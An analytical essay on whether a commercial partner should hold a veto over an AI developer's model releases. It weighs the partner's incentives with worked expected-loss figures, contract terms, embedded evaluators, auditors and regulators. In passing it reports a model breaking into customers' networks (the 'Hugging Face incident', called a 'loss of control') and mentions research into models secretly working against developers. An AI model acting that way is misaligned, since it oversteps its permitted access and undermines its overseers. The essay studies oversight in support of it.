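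A partner also has something to lose from an unsafe release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system is under control only if someone can notice that it is going badly wrong, object, halt it and undo the decision, and stands to lose something by failing to act. The paper points out that independent evaluators can warn but not stop anything, whereas in a rocket launch a "no-go" from any one station holds the rocket, and nobody has to win an argument. Bexley could hold a release in the same way. If it approved a model that then broke into its customers' networks, it would lose some of those customers. However, the paper also says the outside checker should be financially independent of the developer, and Bexley takes a fee on every sale.

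In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) make the best scholarly case for investor power, though they don't propose a safety veto. They criticise "self-appointed mission guardians", who can sacrifice investors' profits for a cause and answer to nobody. Unilever accepted such guardians when it bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000. In July 2021 the guardians announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value in the dispute that followed, and then gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern, in which guardians hurt investors and defeat their own aim, in the attempt to dismiss Sam Altman, after which some of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers eventually left.

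Fried and Reiter favour letting investors remove the guardians, as a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could before its stock market listing. That power would mainly restrain excessive caution, so it gives no reason to expect investors to stop a dangerous release. Part of their argument does help Bexley, because Bexley would lose money on its shares by delaying a safe model, and a trustee would not. But their evidence is only two failures, one of which involved ice cream rather than AI.

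### The case against

Weiss also makes the best case against a partner's veto. He cites a survey of 79 corporate investment units in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic goals, such as early access to a start-up's technology. An investor that mainly wants early access may push for faster development and disregard the risks. It doesn't need a formal right to apply this pressure if the developer depends on its money or computers.

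He illustrates this with a company whose directors care only about society's interests. Its first product would be worth 5 to society if released now, or 15 if the company first added a safety feature. The investor threatens to withdraw its funding, which would close the company, unless the product comes out immediately. The directors give in because 5 is better than nothing, and society loses the 10 that the feature would have added. If the product would instead do net harm of 5 without the feature and net good of 5 with it, the directors let the company close, and society loses the net good of 5 that the safer version would have done.

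A veto would not help in either case, since an investor that wants an early release has no reason to use one. But Weiss's example depends on the developer being unable to survive without this one investor. Anthropic, which held well over $100 billion in cash by late 2026, is in a much stronger position.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, makes a similar argument about OpenAI and Anthropic. It describes Microsoft as an "investor-supplier" in its account of Altman's reinstatement, and predicts that people and companies with large stakes in future profits will pull both developers towards profit. If that prediction is right, a veto for Bexley would go to one of the parties most likely to want a quick release.

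Bexley could also use a veto as commercial leverage. It could withhold consent to a safe model until Larkspur agreed to pay more for computing power, and call the delay a safety review. The public would have no direct way to correct this, because Bexley's directors answer to its shareholders. Even a veto used honestly might achieve little if it applied to only one developer. Fried and Reiter point out that when one company gives up a profitable opportunity for its mission, others rush to take it. Similarly, Larkspur's customers could buy a similar model from a less careful rival.

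These objections are much weaker against a veto that covers only Bexley's own products. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that the developer has the best claim to decide whether a model is safe to release at all, because it may see dangerous capabilities that its customers cannot. The companies that use the model have the best claim to decide what it does in their own business. Under that division, Bexley should be able to keep a model out of its office software, but it should not be able to stop Larkspur from offering the model on Larkspur's website.

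### What the partner stands to gain and lose

Suppose Larkspur has finished a model and could spend four more months on safeguards. The delay would cost it $2 billion and cut the chance of a disaster by 1.5 percentage points. A disaster would cost Larkspur $50 billion and outsiders $300 billion. Bexley owns 27% of Larkspur.

| | Cost of the delay | Expected loss avoided | Net effect of the delay |
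|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur | $2 billion | 1.5% × $50 billion = $0.75 billion | –$1.25 billion |
| Bexley, as a shareholder | 27% × $2 billion = $0.54 billion | 27% × $0.75 billion = $0.20 billion | –$0.34 billion |
| Society, including Larkspur | $2 billion | 1.5% × $350 billion = $5.25 billion | +$3.25 billion |

Society gains $3.25 billion from the delay, but Larkspur loses $1.25 billion and would rather release the model now. Bexley bears 27% of that loss, so it would not veto the release.

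The size of Bexley's stake doesn't affect this choice, because a shareholder bears the same fraction of the costs as it receives of the benefits. Larkspur gains from a delay only if it cuts the risk by more than 4 percentage points, since 4% of $50 billion equals the $2 billion cost of the delay. That threshold is the same for a shareholder with 1% or 49%. Society gains from any cut of more than about 0.57 points ($2 billion divided by $350 billion). If the cut is between 0.57 and 4 points, a partner whose only interest is its shares would approve a release that society would want to delay.

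Bexley would instead veto the release if a disaster would also cost its other business more than $22.5 billion, for example through lawsuits or lost cloud customers. Above that amount, 1.5% of the further loss exceeds $0.3375 billion, which the table rounds to $0.34 billion. If the delay also cost Bexley $0.3 billion in fees from selling the model, the threshold would rise to $42.5 billion.

A disaster that customers blamed on a partner worth $3 trillion could easily cost it $22.5 billion, which is less than 1% of its value. This is the best financial argument for a veto. Customers would be more likely to blame Bexley if it had approved the model, so having a veto would give Bexley more reason to be careful. The added risk of blame might also make Bexley reluctant to accept a veto.

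Now suppose Bexley sells a competing model that would earn it an extra $0.5 billion during the delay. A veto would leave Bexley about $0.16 billion ahead, so it would block the release even if it had no interest in safety. Its selfish choice would also benefit society. But if the four months of work would make Larkspur's model no safer, Bexley would lose $0.54 billion as a shareholder. It would still veto the release if it stood to earn an extra $0.6 billion from its own model, and Larkspur would lose $2 billion with no gain in safety.

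The calculations leave out what customers lose by waiting and what other companies gain. They also assume that everyone knows the delay cuts the risk by 1.5 points. If the true figure were half a point, society would lose $0.25 billion by waiting. Larkspur and Bexley could honestly disagree about a difference that small, so a contract can't simply require Bexley to veto dangerous models.

### The terms a working veto would need

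The joint Microsoft–OpenAI board reportedly learned of one public test only after it had begun, so a new agreement would need to be much more precise. Larkspur and Bexley would have to settle at least seven matters.

- The trigger determines which models need Bexley's consent. Larkspur could agree to seek it for any model that reaches a set score on dangerous tasks, but even experts can disagree about whether a model has crossed a line. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A trigger at release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that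 tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development.
- Access to test results lets Bexley judge the model for itself. If Bexley is a competitor, Larkspur has good reason to withhold details of how it trained the model. The companies could limit access to a Bexley team that doesn't work on Bexley's own models. This fails if the team passes on what it learns, or if Larkspur leaves out a bad result that the team doesn't know to ask for.
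- A deadline stops Bexley from blocking a model by never finishing its review. If it is too short, Bexley has to decide before it understands the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long they take to build a system and how long checking it takes. If Larkspur finishes a new model every six weeks and a proper check takes ten, a thirty-day limit guarantees poor reviews.
- The default determines what happens if the two companies still disagree at the deadline. As with a tied vote on a joint board, either Larkspur may go ahead and the veto is empty, or Bexley can block the model for any reason at all.
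- An independent tie-breaker could decide such disputes within, say, two weeks. Few organisations have the skill to do this, and the best-known ones rely on developers for access to models. A tie-breaker that hopes to work with Larkspur again may hesitate to rule against it.
- The remedy for a bypass has to make it unattractive for Larkspur to release the model anyway. Ordinary damages would probably fail, because they compensate Bexley for its own loss, and in the example Bexley's shares gain from an early release. A fixed payment would have to exceed $1.25 billion, the amount Larkspur saves by not waiting. A court order would work better if Bexley could get one before the launch.
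- The veto also has to survive renegotiation. Two companies can amend any contract they have made with each other, including a clause that forbids amendments, and Microsoft and OpenAI have amended theirs repeatedly. Bexley might give up its veto in return for a larger share of revenue. Larkspur and Bexley could prevent this by requiring a regulator's consent to any change, but the regulator would have to be willing to refuse.

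Even with all these terms, nobody would know whether the veto worked until Bexley used it. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". To test the veto, Bexley could refuse consent to the launch of a harmless test model and see whether Larkspur's staff and systems halted it.

### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

An outside auditor checks a developer's safety controls and reports on them. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can follow a model through training and talk to staff. Neither usually sells a competing model.

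| Reviewer | Can it stop a release? | Can the developer end its role? | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner with a veto | Yes | Only as the contract allows | Shares, sales fees and perhaps a rival model |
| Outside auditor | No | Usually | Fees from the developer |
| Embedded evaluator | No | Yes, unless a contract or law prevents it | Need for continued access |
| Regulator | Sometimes, under the law | No | Political pressure |

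In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and publish.

Anthropic has given evaluators more access than OpenAI has. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, in October it gave six METR employees office space, company laptops and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk teams have. METR can publish its findings without approval, but Anthropic may remove certain material, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according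 to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Some of Anthropic's other evaluators, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Amazon and Google would fail that test. Accenture, a consulting firm and one of Anthropic's evaluators, may be only a little more independent, because Anthropic pays for its work and the two run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such arrangements.

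Publication rights are less useful if the developer can remove the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), produced under an earlier arrangement, stated METR's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would have helped other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's judgment.

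OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will place six people at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a second pilot, which lasts six weeks and covers OpenAI's own alignment tests.

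UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues, correctly judging by the published limits, that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

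None of these evaluators has a published right to stop a release. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't take back. A month later, Anthropic announced METR's publication rights, which partly meet his objection because expelling METR after a critical report would attract a lot of attention. His point about staff still stands. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that those banks get whole teams of examiners.

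### Regulators and a stop that isn't the partner's

Bank examiners also have legal authority, which embedded evaluators at AI developers lack. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but it does not require the state's approval before a release. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with enforcement due to begin in August 2026. But that power applies only within the EU and is better suited to a model already on sale than to one about to be released.

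Regulators can also sue. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can't dismiss a court the way it can end a pilot, but the suit came four months after the break-in.

In a 2025 article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law should require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. The committee could act before a launch, and the company couldn't abolish it. But it would still depend on the company's staff for information, as OpenAI's committee does, and its members might be reluctant to stop a product the chief executive wanted.

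Embedded evaluators could become much more useful if their findings had consequences. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if developers give the findings no weight in their decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest moving from publication to a contract that lets an outsider order a stop, and then to a law. They say banking supervision developed similarly, starting as an agreement among the banks and only later becoming binding.

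A partner such as Bexley could help by making its next investment conditional on Larkspur's promise not to release a model above an agreed threshold until an evaluator had approved it. The evaluator would have no shares in Larkspur and no rival model to protect, and Bexley would have the money and legal standing to enforce the promise in court. But Bexley could waive the condition if it wanted an early launch, so the contract should also give the evaluator the right to enforce the promise.
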